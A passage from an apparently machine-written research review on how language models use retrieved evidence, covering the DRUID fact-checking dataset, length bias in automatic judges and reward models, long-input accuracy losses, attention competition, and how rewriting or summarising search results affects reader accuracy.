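| Llama, refuting | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
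| Pythia, supporting | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Pythia, refuting | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

On the constructed datasets, both models used supporting evidence more than refuting evidence. On DRUID, Llama used refuting evidence more, and neither model's average context use was negative. Hagström and colleagues conclude that constructed datasets inflate context use and exaggerate repulsion.

The first conclusion fits supporting evidence best, though even there Pythia scored lower on CounterFact than on DRUID. With supporting and refuting evidence weighted equally, Llama averaged 0.28 on DRUID, slightly higher than on CounterFact (0.25) or ConflictQA (0.24). Llama appeared more responsive to supporting evidence and less responsive to refuting evidence on the constructed datasets than on DRUID.

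"Repulsion" is also a misleading description of how Llama behaved on ConflictQA. It answered "True" for 5,709 of the 8,023 claims without evidence but for only 2,826 with the refuting passage, so the evidence clearly made it less likely to accept the claims. Its ACU was negative because most of the lost "True" answers became "None" and its "False" answers fell too. The term better fits Pythia, whose "True" answers rose from 5,927 to 7,766 when it was given evidence against the claims.

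Llama's high score for refuting evidence on DRUID also needs careful interpretation. Llama answered "False" in 1,614 of the 1,760 cases without evidence and in 1,528 with it. The passages can't have changed many answers to "False", so the score must largely reflect higher confidence in an answer that Llama already gave. Supporting evidence could change more answers, since Llama initially answered "False" in 528 of the 909 cases. That number fell to 124 with the evidence, but "None" answers rose by 274 and "True" answers by only 130.

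Prompt wording could account for some of the differences between datasets. The researchers asked Llama whether the claim was true when they gave it no evidence, but whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim when they did, so ACU includes any effect of changing the question. They also chose the prompts that worked best on 390 examples from DRUID, which may have raised the scores on that dataset. When they used a simpler prompt without worked examples, Llama's average over all the evidence in DRUID, including the insufficient passages, fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

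The same text could also push the two models in opposite directions. One DRUID passage plainly states that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes do not reveal whether the ingredients are safe. It increased Llama's confidence that the claim was false (ACU 0.39) but shifted Pythia towards "true" (−0.25). The passage's length and overlap with the claim were the same for both models, so those features alone cannot predict how a given model will respond.

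### Which features went with context use

The researchers ranked the passages by a feature, such as length, and again by ACU, then used Spearman correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means the rankings have little relation to each other. The researchers calculated the correlation separately for each model, dataset and type of evidence.

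In ConflictQA, word overlap had the strongest correlation. Llama tended to use supporting passages more when they contained a larger share of the claim's words. In DRUID, no similarity measure had more than a low correlation with ACU, and Hagström and colleagues conclude that query-context similarity by itself cannot predict context use in realistic settings.

Length correlated more consistently with context use, at least for refuting evidence. Llama was less likely to follow long refuting passages in both ConflictQA and DRUID. The researchers attribute the absence of this pattern in CounterFact to the dataset's artificial text, but a simpler reason may be that CounterFact has no long passages.

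References to outside sources had low correlations in both ConflictQA and DRUID, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' result for scientific references. Perplexity was no better than the other single features at indicating when a model would fail to use evidence from DRUID.

The origin of a passage was more informative. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. The researchers expect much the same explanation to apply to passages that appeared after the claim and to fact-checkers' summaries of their own articles. These three categories overlap a good deal. About 41% of DRUID's passages come from fact-checking sites, 17% are fact-checkers' own summaries, and half appeared after the claim.

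A fact-checker's passage could lower the model's probability that a claim was true even when the passage supported the claim and closely matched its wording. For a claim about how quickly carbon dioxide is building up in the atmosphere, the supporting passage states that concentrations are rising faster than at any time in 50,000 years and that social media posts had claimed this "accurately". With this passage in the context, Llama's probability for "True" fell from 0.67 to 0.26, for an ACU of −0.36. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

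The correlations were largely the same with the simpler prompt, even though the average ACU scores changed considerably. The correlations are therefore less likely to have depended on one particular set of instructions.

### Why single features may correlate weakly

Hagström and colleagues suggest that features act in combination. In their experience, fact-checking articles tend to use assertive, direct language, address the claim itself and give several arguments. Each of these features might have only a small effect, while an article with all of them is much more convincing.

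This is arithmetically plausible. For ordinary linear correlations, the best combination of several unrelated features has a correlation equal to the square root of the sum of their squared correlations. Five such features with correlations of 0.15 each would together reach √(5 × 0.15²), or about 0.34. But the researchers offer the idea as a hypothesis and did not test it. One direct test would be to predict ACU from all the measured features at once, check the predictions on new claims, and then see whether knowing the website still improved them.

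A single feature that the researchers did not measure, rather than a combination, might explain the result for fact-checking sites. One candidate is how explicitly a passage states its verdict. Fact-checkers usually say whether a claim is false, whereas other pages may leave the reader to infer it. Crowdworkers would probably also label passages with explicit verdicts more reliably, so labelling errors would lower those passages' ACU scores less.

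Sampling noise is unlikely to be masking large correlations. If the passages are treated as independent, a correlation needs to exceed only about 0.07 to be statistically significant with DRUID's 909 supporting passages, and about 0.05 with its 1,760 refuting ones. A significant correlation can therefore still be tiny, since one of 0.07 would account for only about 0.5% of the variation in the rankings.

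Noise in the measurements is a bigger concern because it weakens correlations. If length had a true correlation of 0.40 with context use but half the variation in ACU were random, the measured correlation would be about 0.28. The crowdworkers' disagreements and the rescaling of very small probabilities both add noise to ACU. However, the same scores were more clearly related to the type of website, so noise in ACU cannot easily explain why length and similarity showed weaker relationships on the same passages.

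A narrow range of values can also hide a relationship. In CounterFact, for example, the supporting evidence is always identical to the claim, so its Jaccard similarity is always 1 and can't correlate with anything. A narrow range doesn't explain why overlap correlated less with context use in DRUID than in ConflictQA, because DRUID has the wider spread on every measure in the table above.

The selection of passages for DRUID could also hide a preference for overlap. The Cohere re-ranker probably favoured passages that shared the claim's words as well as those that addressed its substance, so a passage with little overlap had to be good in other ways to get into the dataset. If low-overlap passages in DRUID are unusually informative as a result, their better content could cancel out the effect of a preference for overlap. Removing sentences that nearly repeated the claim also took out some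 of the cases where this preference would be easiest to see, although about 5% of the passages still contain the claim word for word.

Some non-linear effects could also go unnoticed. Spearman correlation uses ranks, so it can detect any relationship that keeps going in one direction, even if the effect levels off, but it can miss one that reverses. Suppose five passages of increasing length have ACU scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, perhaps because the short ones lack detail and the long ones bury it. Their Spearman correlation is zero, although length predicts the scores perfectly. Plotting average ACU for short, medium and long passages would reveal this pattern.

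The weaker correlation for similarity may also come more from showing the models one passage at a time than from using real web text. Wan and colleagues also used real web pages, and they found strong correlations for similarity. In their paired tests and those by Tan and colleagues, a slight preference for similar wording could determine which passage a model favoured when the two were otherwise closely matched. The same preference might barely affect how far a single passage moves a model's probabilities. Hundreds of DRUID's claims have evidence on both sides, so researchers could run the paired test on that dataset too.

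Conversely, the correlation with overlap in ConflictQA may have been too high. A passage labelled as supporting, such as the one about the religious organisation, may share few words with the claim because it is barely relevant. A model that ignored such passages because they were irrelevant would appear to prefer overlap. DRUID's stances were labelled by hand, which should reduce this effect, so its lower correlation could be more accurate.

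In the thesis *Representations, Retrieval, and Evaluation in Knowledge-Intensive Natural Language Processing*, Hagström concludes more broadly that findings from constructed datasets may not transfer to real-world settings. That would matter for studies of the cues and for attempts to change how models use context. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such attempts in *CUB*. DRUID also reflects real use only in part, since it covers only English claims and a single task, fact-checking. Wangsajaya and colleagues later used DRUID to study the effects of training.

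Hagström and colleagues say that their correlations do not identify causes, and they expect DRUID, like all retrieved text, to contain many confounders. For example, Llama might follow long refuting passages less because of their length itself, because they contain more background and qualifications, or because they describe the false claim at greater length before rejecting it. Shortening a passage would help only if the cut removed the cause.

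## 2024 to 2026: whether longer contexts are favoured or neglected

In the tests with DRUID, Llama was less likely to follow long refuting passages. In Xie and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT favoured the longer of two conflicting passages. Research on language models contains many claims that models prefer long text and many that they use it badly. These claims often don't conflict, because "length" can mean at least three quantities that vary separately.

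"Length" can refer to the length of a passage relative to its rival, the total length of the input, or the length of a response that a judge grades. In the Orwick example, passage B is about 1.9 times as long as passage A. If a search adds 18 passages about other bridges, the total input grows roughly tenfold, but the ratio between A and B stays the same. A judge might give a higher mark to a paragraph about Peter Holm than to his name alone, but the judge grades the response after the reader has chosen between the passages.

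Most of the evidence that models prefer long text concerns graded responses, while the evidence that they use it badly mostly concerns the length of the total input. DRUID's correlation does not clearly belong to either group, because Llama received one passage at a time. A longer passage therefore also meant a longer input, and there was no other passage to compare it with.

### Automatic judges and longer responses

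AlpacaEval tests how well models follow 805 typical user instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a model can change its win rate by writing longer or shorter responses. The baseline model scores 50% against its own standard responses by definition. It scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise but keep all the necessary information.

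Some of that difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful. AlpacaEval's developers at first did not control for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. But model developers competing on a leaderboard can gain places by making their models wordier.

Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

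probability of winning = logistic(M + φ × tanh(D ÷ σ) + I)

M is the difference in quality between the two models, and the term I adjusts for the instruction's difficulty. D is the difference in length between the two responses, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length counts for less when one response is already much longer than the other. The regression estimates φ, the weight on length, separately for each model. The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

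Suppose M and I add up to −0.4, φ is 1 and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

After the correction, the baseline model scored 51.6% with detailed responses and 41.9% with concise ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between responses from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

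The regression cannot separate padding from useful detail. If a longer response wins because it covers something the shorter one omits, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length. Even after the correction, Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when concise and 30.3% when detailed, and the gap could reflect leftover bias or a real difference in quality. A correction can also create a new way to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and left only the strongest intact, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

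### Later judges and reward models

Only some judge models from 2024 and 2025 favour longer responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of responses in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

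With 50 pairs, the margin of error on such a score can be up to 0.28, so only the first two scores are clearly different from zero. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a truncated copy. All five judges chose the complete response in at least 88% of these, so even the judges that gave no credit for padding could detect missing content.

In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, people and models rated the same responses. GPT-4o mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the human raters did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 mini favoured them by about 2 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This last figure is the most informative, because the human raters saw no difference in quality that could justify the choice.

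Reward models, which score responses while a language model is in training, can favour shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. Four did better when the correct solution was the concise one. AllenAI's 8B model, for example, had an accuracy of 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. The exception was DeBERTa, with 49.5% for concise correct solutions and 83.7% for verbose ones. A long solution to a mathematics problem has more steps that can look wrong, which may be why this result differs from those for general chat.

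As Chen and colleagues' results suggested, such preferences need not carry over to the contexts that a reader follows.

### Long inputs with all the evidence intact

A model may do badly on a long input simply because it fails to find the relevant part. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, plus a task of adding three variables from a list of 50. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays by Paul Graham filling the space between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

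When inputs were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On an addition task, accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within about the first 7,000 tokens.

The recitation was a separate run, so it shows that the model could find the evidence when asked to, but not that it did so while solving the problem. Du and colleagues propose a fix consistent with this interpretation, in which the model first recites the evidence and then solves the problem from the recitation alone. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

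The essays might also have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Both open models still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens, and Llama lost 48 on the addition task. When the researchers moved the evidence next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Models tend to use material at either end of a long input better than material in the middle, so this position should have helped.

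Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, and scored perfectly on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics.

Finally, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the two open models with a mask, which stops a model from attending to chosen tokens. The models could then attend only to the evidence and the question, but the position numbers still placed the evidence far from the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy on general knowledge fell by 21.1 points from 62.8%, and Mistral's fell by 11.8 points from 53.8%. Du and colleagues conclude that length lowers accuracy even without distraction.

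### Whether blank or hidden text is a fair test of length

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that conclusion for tasks that only require looking something up. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The rest was neutral text, such as random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when the neutral text was visible, but only 48% to 54% when a mask hid it.

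Masking the filler therefore harmed performance, although the filler itself did not. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking leaves in the position numbers, because models are not trained on such gaps. Blank space causes a similar problem. On the general-knowledge questions that Du and colleagues used, the same small model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space.

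These results weaken the evidence from the two experiments that seemed to best isolate the effect of length, but they don't show that length is harmless in tasks that require reasoning. Liu tested visible neutral text on the general-knowledge questions only up to 4,096 tokens, and the models in the lookup task had no more than 3 billion parameters. Repeating Du and colleagues' mathematics test with 30,000 tokens of ordinary neutral text would be a more direct check.

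### Competing text at a fixed length

Liu argues that what hurts lookup is competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens it has read. The weight on the evidence depends on its own score, s*, and on the scores of all the other tokens, sⱼ:

weight on evidence = exp(s*) ÷ (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

If exp(s*) is 100, a thousand irrelevant tokens at 0.01 each add only 10 to the denominator, which leaves the evidence with 91% of the weight. Three near-copies of the evidence, at 100 each, would cut its share to 25%.

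To test this, Liu replaced the neutral text with sentences in the same form as the evidence, some of which gave a different code for the river. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. On shorter inputs, five models were right at least 97% of the time when no sentence contradicted the evidence, and between 25% and 52% of the time when at least one did.

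These are unusually arbitrary inter-context conflicts. If two sentences give different codes for the river, the text gives no reason to prefer either, so even an ideal reader could only guess and would be right half the time. The 32,000-token inputs contained about 50 contradictions on average, so a guess would be right about 2% of the time. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore occurs because the question has no determinable answer. Across all the trials, the attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

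Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, ran a more realistic version in which the question had one right answer. Each input held 20 excerpts of about 50 words from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. Only one excerpt contained the answer. In the hard condition, the other 19 were those that the keyword search method BM25 ranked highest for the question. In the control, the researchers kept four of these 19 and replaced the other 15 with excerpts ranked much lower. The two inputs were almost equally long, at around 1,500 tokens.

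| Reader | Score | Answer excerpt alone | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong and 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Exact answers | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Phi-2 | F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Exact answers | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 |

F1 gives partial credit for words the response shares with the correct answer. Every score improved when the competitors were weaker, though Qwen's gain in exact answers was small enough to be due to chance. Length barely changed, so it cannot explain the improvement.

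For both models, the swap restored only about 23% of the F1 lost when the other excerpts were added. The remaining loss could come from the four strong competitors, from having 20 excerpts to read or from length itself. With 80-word excerpts, the swap raised Qwen's F1 by only 0.020 and did not improve exact answers. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts preserve more of the surrounding text, which makes it easier to tell which one has the answer. If so, longer excerpts would help the model even though they lengthen the input.

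BM25 matches keywords, so the experiment is also relevant to context-query similarity. Passages that resemble the question can make a model miss the answer even when they contain no competing answer, although a shared topic may matter as much as shared words.

### Long inputs without matching words

Word overlap can also help a model find the right passage. Many tests of long inputs hide one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a lot of other text, and the question often repeats words from the needle. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) used questions that share almost no words with the needle. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

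NoLiMa tested whether 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens could use a relevant sentence (the "needle") placed in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their score on short inputs. The score of GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The models did much better, even on long inputs, when the question used the needle's own words, so their difficulty was largely in connecting the question to the needle without shared words.

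Smaller models have the same weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports scores for two of them on this benchmark and on QA-1, an ordinary question-answering task.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
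| Qwen3 4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% |

The two tasks differ in more than word overlap, so the table does not show how much of the gap is due to overlap. But how much a longer input lowers scores clearly depends on the task. Shortening the input does not always help. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that LLMLingua-2, which compresses prompts by deleting words, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on QA-1 at 32,000 tokens from 77.0% to 49.4%, probably because it deleted words that the model needed.

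### The relative length of two conflicting passages

No experiment found so far changes only the relative length of two conflicting passages. Several come close, but Xie and colleagues' longer passages often contained more reasoning, and Chen and colleagues tested length only with passages that agreed. Wan and colleagues found that adding irrelevant sentences did not make a page more convincing, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a table did sway the models.

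These results suggest that extra text makes models more likely to use a passage when it supports or repeats the answer, and that padding has little effect. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks. Training may also matter, since Wangsajaya and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted models towards shorter contexts.

A cleaner test would move the same neutral sentence from one passage to the other. In the Orwick example, adding "The town lies on a small river in the north." to passage A makes the passages 141 and 183 characters long. Adding it to passage B makes them 96 and 228. The total is 324 characters either way, but B goes from 1.3 times as long as A to 2.4 times. The added sentence would not change the similarity scores if researchers scored each passage by its best-matching sentence, as Tan and colleagues did. They would need many such pairs,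 in both orders and with invented facts, so that neither the passages' position nor the model's memory could determine the answer.

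## May 2026: changing the wording and length while keeping the answer

A reader model may do badly with a shortened or rewritten document because the answer was lost, not because the length or wording changed. In May 2026, Ross tried to separate these two causes by changing the form of search results in thirteen ways and checking each time whether the correct answer was still there. For three of the four reader models, accuracy depended mostly on whether the answer was still present, and the new length or wording made little difference.

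### Fourteen versions of the same documents

The 2,391 questions came from KILT-NQ, a version of Natural Questions that links questions to the Wikipedia pages containing their answers. The reader received five documents per question. Ross made sure that at least one of them held the answer, adding it if the search had missed it. All five then went through the same change. The fourteen versions were the original text and these thirteen:

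- Five selections kept parts of the original. Two kept only the sentences that scored highest against the question, using either BM25 keyword matching or a neural re-ranker. RECOMP also selected by relevance but kept about half the sentences. LLMLingua-2 and Selective Context deleted about half the text without looking at the question.
- Four summaries came from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model wrote a general summary and a query-focused abstract, which had at most 100 words to help answer the question.
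- Four reformulations came from the same two models. Each model paraphrased the text and also split it into a bulleted list of simple factual statements.

The readers were Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo 12B. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged whether their answers were correct, because a strict text match would reject correct answers that were worded differently.

The same judge measured answer retention, the percentage of documents in which it still found an accepted answer, either exactly or in an equivalent form. It received the question, the accepted answers and the new version of the document known to hold the answer. The untouched originals scored 98.6% and Llama's paraphrases 99.2%, so differences of less than a point probably mean little.

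The judge was told to check whether the answer appeared in the document, which is a weaker test than whether the document still supported it. If a summary of passage A said only that "Anna Lind worked on several bridges", her name would count as retained, even though the summary would not link her to the bridge at Orwick.

### Accuracy with and without the answer

The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 9B. Without any documents, it answered 40.0% of the questions correctly.

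| Version of the documents | Length relative to the original | Answer retention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| List of statements by Gemma | 119% | 98.8% | 81.1% |
| Query-focused abstract by Llama | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| Text pruned by LLMLingua-2 | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| Text pruned by Selective Context | 51% | 81.9% | 69.8% |
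| Sentences chosen by the neural re-ranker | 3.5% | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Sentences chosen by BM25 | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% |

The paraphrase, the list and the abstract did not differ significantly from the originals in accuracy. The abstract and the BM25 sentences were both under 4% of the original length, but their accuracies differed by 20 points.

A rough calculation suggests that retention can account for most of that gap. If Qwen is right 82% of the time when the answer survives, and otherwise 40% of the time, as it is without documents, its accuracy on the BM25 sentences should be 0.528 × 82% + 0.472 × 40%, or about 62%. The observed figure is 60.7%. For Selective Context, the same calculation predicts 74%, above the observed 69.8%, so broken text may have lowered accuracy further there. The calculation ignores answers in the other four documents, which Ross found in some cases.

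### Length, similarity and fluency

Cutting the input to a fiftieth of its length neither helped nor hurt Qwen much, as long as the answer was kept. But Ross changed all five documents together, so the experiment mainly varied the total length of the input, as the tests with filler text did. It provides little evidence on whether a model is more likely to use the longer of two passages.

Closer similarity to the question didn't improve accuracy either. BM25 chose the sentences whose words best matched the question, and these gave Qwen its worst score because they often left out the answer. The query-focused abstracts kept the answer but were no better than paraphrases written without the question. With the original documents, Qwen correctly answered 1,076 questions that it had got wrong from memory, and got 88 wrong that it had got right from memory. With Llama's abstracts, the figures were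 1,052 and 78, so the abstracts both helped and misled it slightly less often.

The model that wrote the abstracts was told to say so when a document contained nothing useful, which should have helped Qwen further by removing some distracting text. Even so, Qwen was no more accurate with the abstracts than with the full documents.

Fluency had a small effect at most. Ross describes the text pruned by LLMLingua-2 as incoherent, but it lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 4.2 for Gemma. These losses are statistically significant, and they may understate the effect because the models may have answered some questions from memory. Qwen could not answer 60% of the questions without documents. If its whole loss fell on those questions, its accuracy on them dropped by 3.8 points. LLMLingua-2 did far more harm in the earlier test of Qwen2.5 7B with 32,000-token inputs.

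The four readers also showed no preference for text written by a model from their own family. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.7% with Gemma's general summaries and 70.6% with the larger Llama's.

Answer retention does not easily explain that last figure. Llama's general summaries retained the answer in 94.4% of documents and its query-focused abstracts in 95.2%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 points higher with the abstracts. The abstracts may have stated the answer more directly, or the general summaries may have kept the right name but lost its connection to the question. Checking only whether the answer is present would miss either difference.

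### Mistral-Nemo and the August follow-up

Mistral-Nemo was the clearest exception. Its accuracy was 84.8% with only the correct document and fell to 80.8% with five copies of it. Qwen and Llama showed no such loss. Replacing four of the copies with other search results lowered Mistral-Nemo's accuracy further, to 73.9%.

Either length or repetition could explain the first drop, and Ross leaves the cause open. Shorter text sometimes helped Mistral-Nemo, whose accuracy rose from 73.9% to 77.9% with Gemma's general summaries. But Llama's abstracts, the shortest version, brought no significant improvement, and the lists of statements did no significant harm despite being about 20% longer than the originals.

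In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026) repeated documents again in August, this time using invented events that the readers could not have learned about in training. Without documents, the four readers were right at most 4% of the time. Five copies of a document did not significantly change the accuracy of three readers, but lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B by 3.3 points. Mistral-Nemo was not in this test, so its loss remains unexplained, but it does not seem typical.

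Paraphrasing, however, lowered accuracy more than it had in May. Replacing a single document with a paraphrase reduced accuracy by 2 to 6 points for every reader. Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in both studies, lost 5.7 points, compared with 0.2 in May. In the earlier study, it may have answered from memory when a paraphrase was flawed. The new paraphrases also came from a different model, which the researchers relied on to follow an instruction to preserve all the information. When given five different paraphrases of the document, Llama scored within a point of its original accuracy, as one would expect if each paraphrase had lost different details.

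Ross and colleagues also found large differences between genres. Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.6% of the time with a document written like an encyclopedia entry and 61.9% with one written like a social media post. GPT-4o had been able to answer from every document, but a smaller model may miss an answer that GPT-4o can work out. On a separate set of questions, whose documents never gave the answer in its exact words or close to them, Llama scored 41.7% with one document, compared with 72.6% on the main set. Some of the apparent effect of genre may therefore come from how plainly the documents state the answer.

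Supplying five documents from different genres raised Llama's accuracy to 87.8%. Every such set included an encyclopedia-style document, the kind that Llama handled best on its own, which may explain much of the gain more simply than the variety the researchers credit.

### When an answer needs several documents

Each of Ross's questions could be answered from a single document. Multi-hop questions require facts from several documents, and keeping the evidence has not been enough for these questions.

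In June, *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the answer matters by deleting it. A larger model first rewrote the search results for each question. The researchers then put a placeholder in place of the correct answer or, as a control, in place of a span of the same length elsewhere. Across twelve combinations of models, datasets and rewriting methods, deleting the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the control did.

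A large drop is unsurprising, since a model usually can't answer a question from a text that lacks the answer. The scores before the deletion are more informative. On HotpotQA questions whose rewrites included the answer, rewriting raised Qwen2.5 7B's F1 from 23.9 to 54.4, even though the search results already contained all the supporting paragraphs. The rewrites must have made the evidence easier to use as well as preserving it.

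The answer's position also affects F1. When a rewrite lacked the answer, adding it at the start raised F1 in 10 of the 12 combinations, by up to 9.7 points, while adding it in the middle lowered F1 in nine of them.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, found a smaller effect of position. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B for each arrangement of the same documents. Moving the supporting paragraphs to the front raised F1 by 0.026 to 0.070 on three sets of multi-hop questions, even with all the irrelevant paragraphs kept. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, where some long inputs had been cut off, but it remained when the researchers counted only questions whose evidence was visible in both arrangements. Because each copy learned from its own arrangement, part of the gain may come from easier training.

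### Accuracy when nothing contradicts the answer

Ross measured accuracy with a correct document always present. The other documents were ordinary search results, not written to contradict it. Under these conditions, a preference for a surface cue may be unable to affect the answer.

Suppose one reader favours short passages and another favours long ones. If both receive passage A about the Orwick bridge and four passages about other bridges, both will probably answer "Anna Lind", because only passage A offers an answer. If passage B is added, the reader that favours long passages may switch to "Peter Holm". The two readers would score the same on an accuracy test without passage B.

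Repetition is an example of this difference. In the August test, five copies of a document barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models, including these two, with contradictory tables. A second copy of one table made every model more likely to answer from that table, and the effect was stronger when neither table had a named source.

Ross's results therefore narrow the earlier claims about surface cues but do not refute them. They weaken the case for attributing higher accuracy to a summary's brevity or style, unless someone has checked that the competing versions kept the answer equally often. They do not explain Tan and colleagues' finding that readers favoured generated passages, because that experiment used only questions where each passage contained the answer the reader drew from it.

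Ross also used only one collection of short factual questions and readers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Retention was a by-product of each transformation, so the experiment never varied a single cue while holding retention fixed. The same judge scored both retention and accuracy. If it missed an answer in an unusual format, it could have lowered both scores and made them seem more closely related than they were.

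### A style preference that disappeared

Length, like a missing answer, can mislead researchers into thinking that two groups of texts differ in style. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found an example in July when they compared the sentences that people and language models considered important.

The human choices were 2,523 sets of highlights across 120 web documents. They came from a website, run by one of the researchers, where people highlight passages for their own purposes. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of the same documents by importance, and the researchers counted the top fifth of each ranking as that model's choices. They then compared the sentences that only models had chosen with those that only people had chosen.

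The models at first seemed to favour a particular style, because their sentences differed from the other group in how often they contained verbs typical of definitions, capitalised words, the first person and several clauses. But the models' sentences were also about 20 characters longer on average and tended to come earlier in the document.

A longer sentence is more likely to contain almost any given feature. If each word has a 5% chance of being capitalised, a 20-word sentence has a 64% chance of containing at least one capitalised word (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a 30-word sentence has a 79% chance. Capitalised words would therefore seem more common in the longer sentences, even though the rate per word is the same.

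The researchers therefore compared only sentences of similar length and position. Nine of the eleven features they tested no longer showed a significant difference. Opening connectives and verbs typical of definitions still did at the usual threshold, but not after a correction for testing eleven features. If the features were independent and had no real effect, at least one would pass the usual threshold by chance 43% of the time.

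People and models still chose different sentences, but these features no longer explained the difference. Choosing important sentences is a different task from answering a question, so the result does not show that readers ignore style. Studies of context use can have the same problem. For example, long passages are more likely to contain hedge words, so hedge words may seem to affect how a model uses a passage when the effect comes from length.

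## June 2026: how fine-tuning teaches models to use easy contexts

Most readers in the earlier studies were fully trained models, so the results could not show where their preferences for surface cues came from. In June 2026, Wangsajaya and colleagues tested readers at successive points in their training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the readers more likely to use contexts that were short, resembled the query and had low perplexity. Later training undid these preferences in one model and strengthened at least one of them in another.

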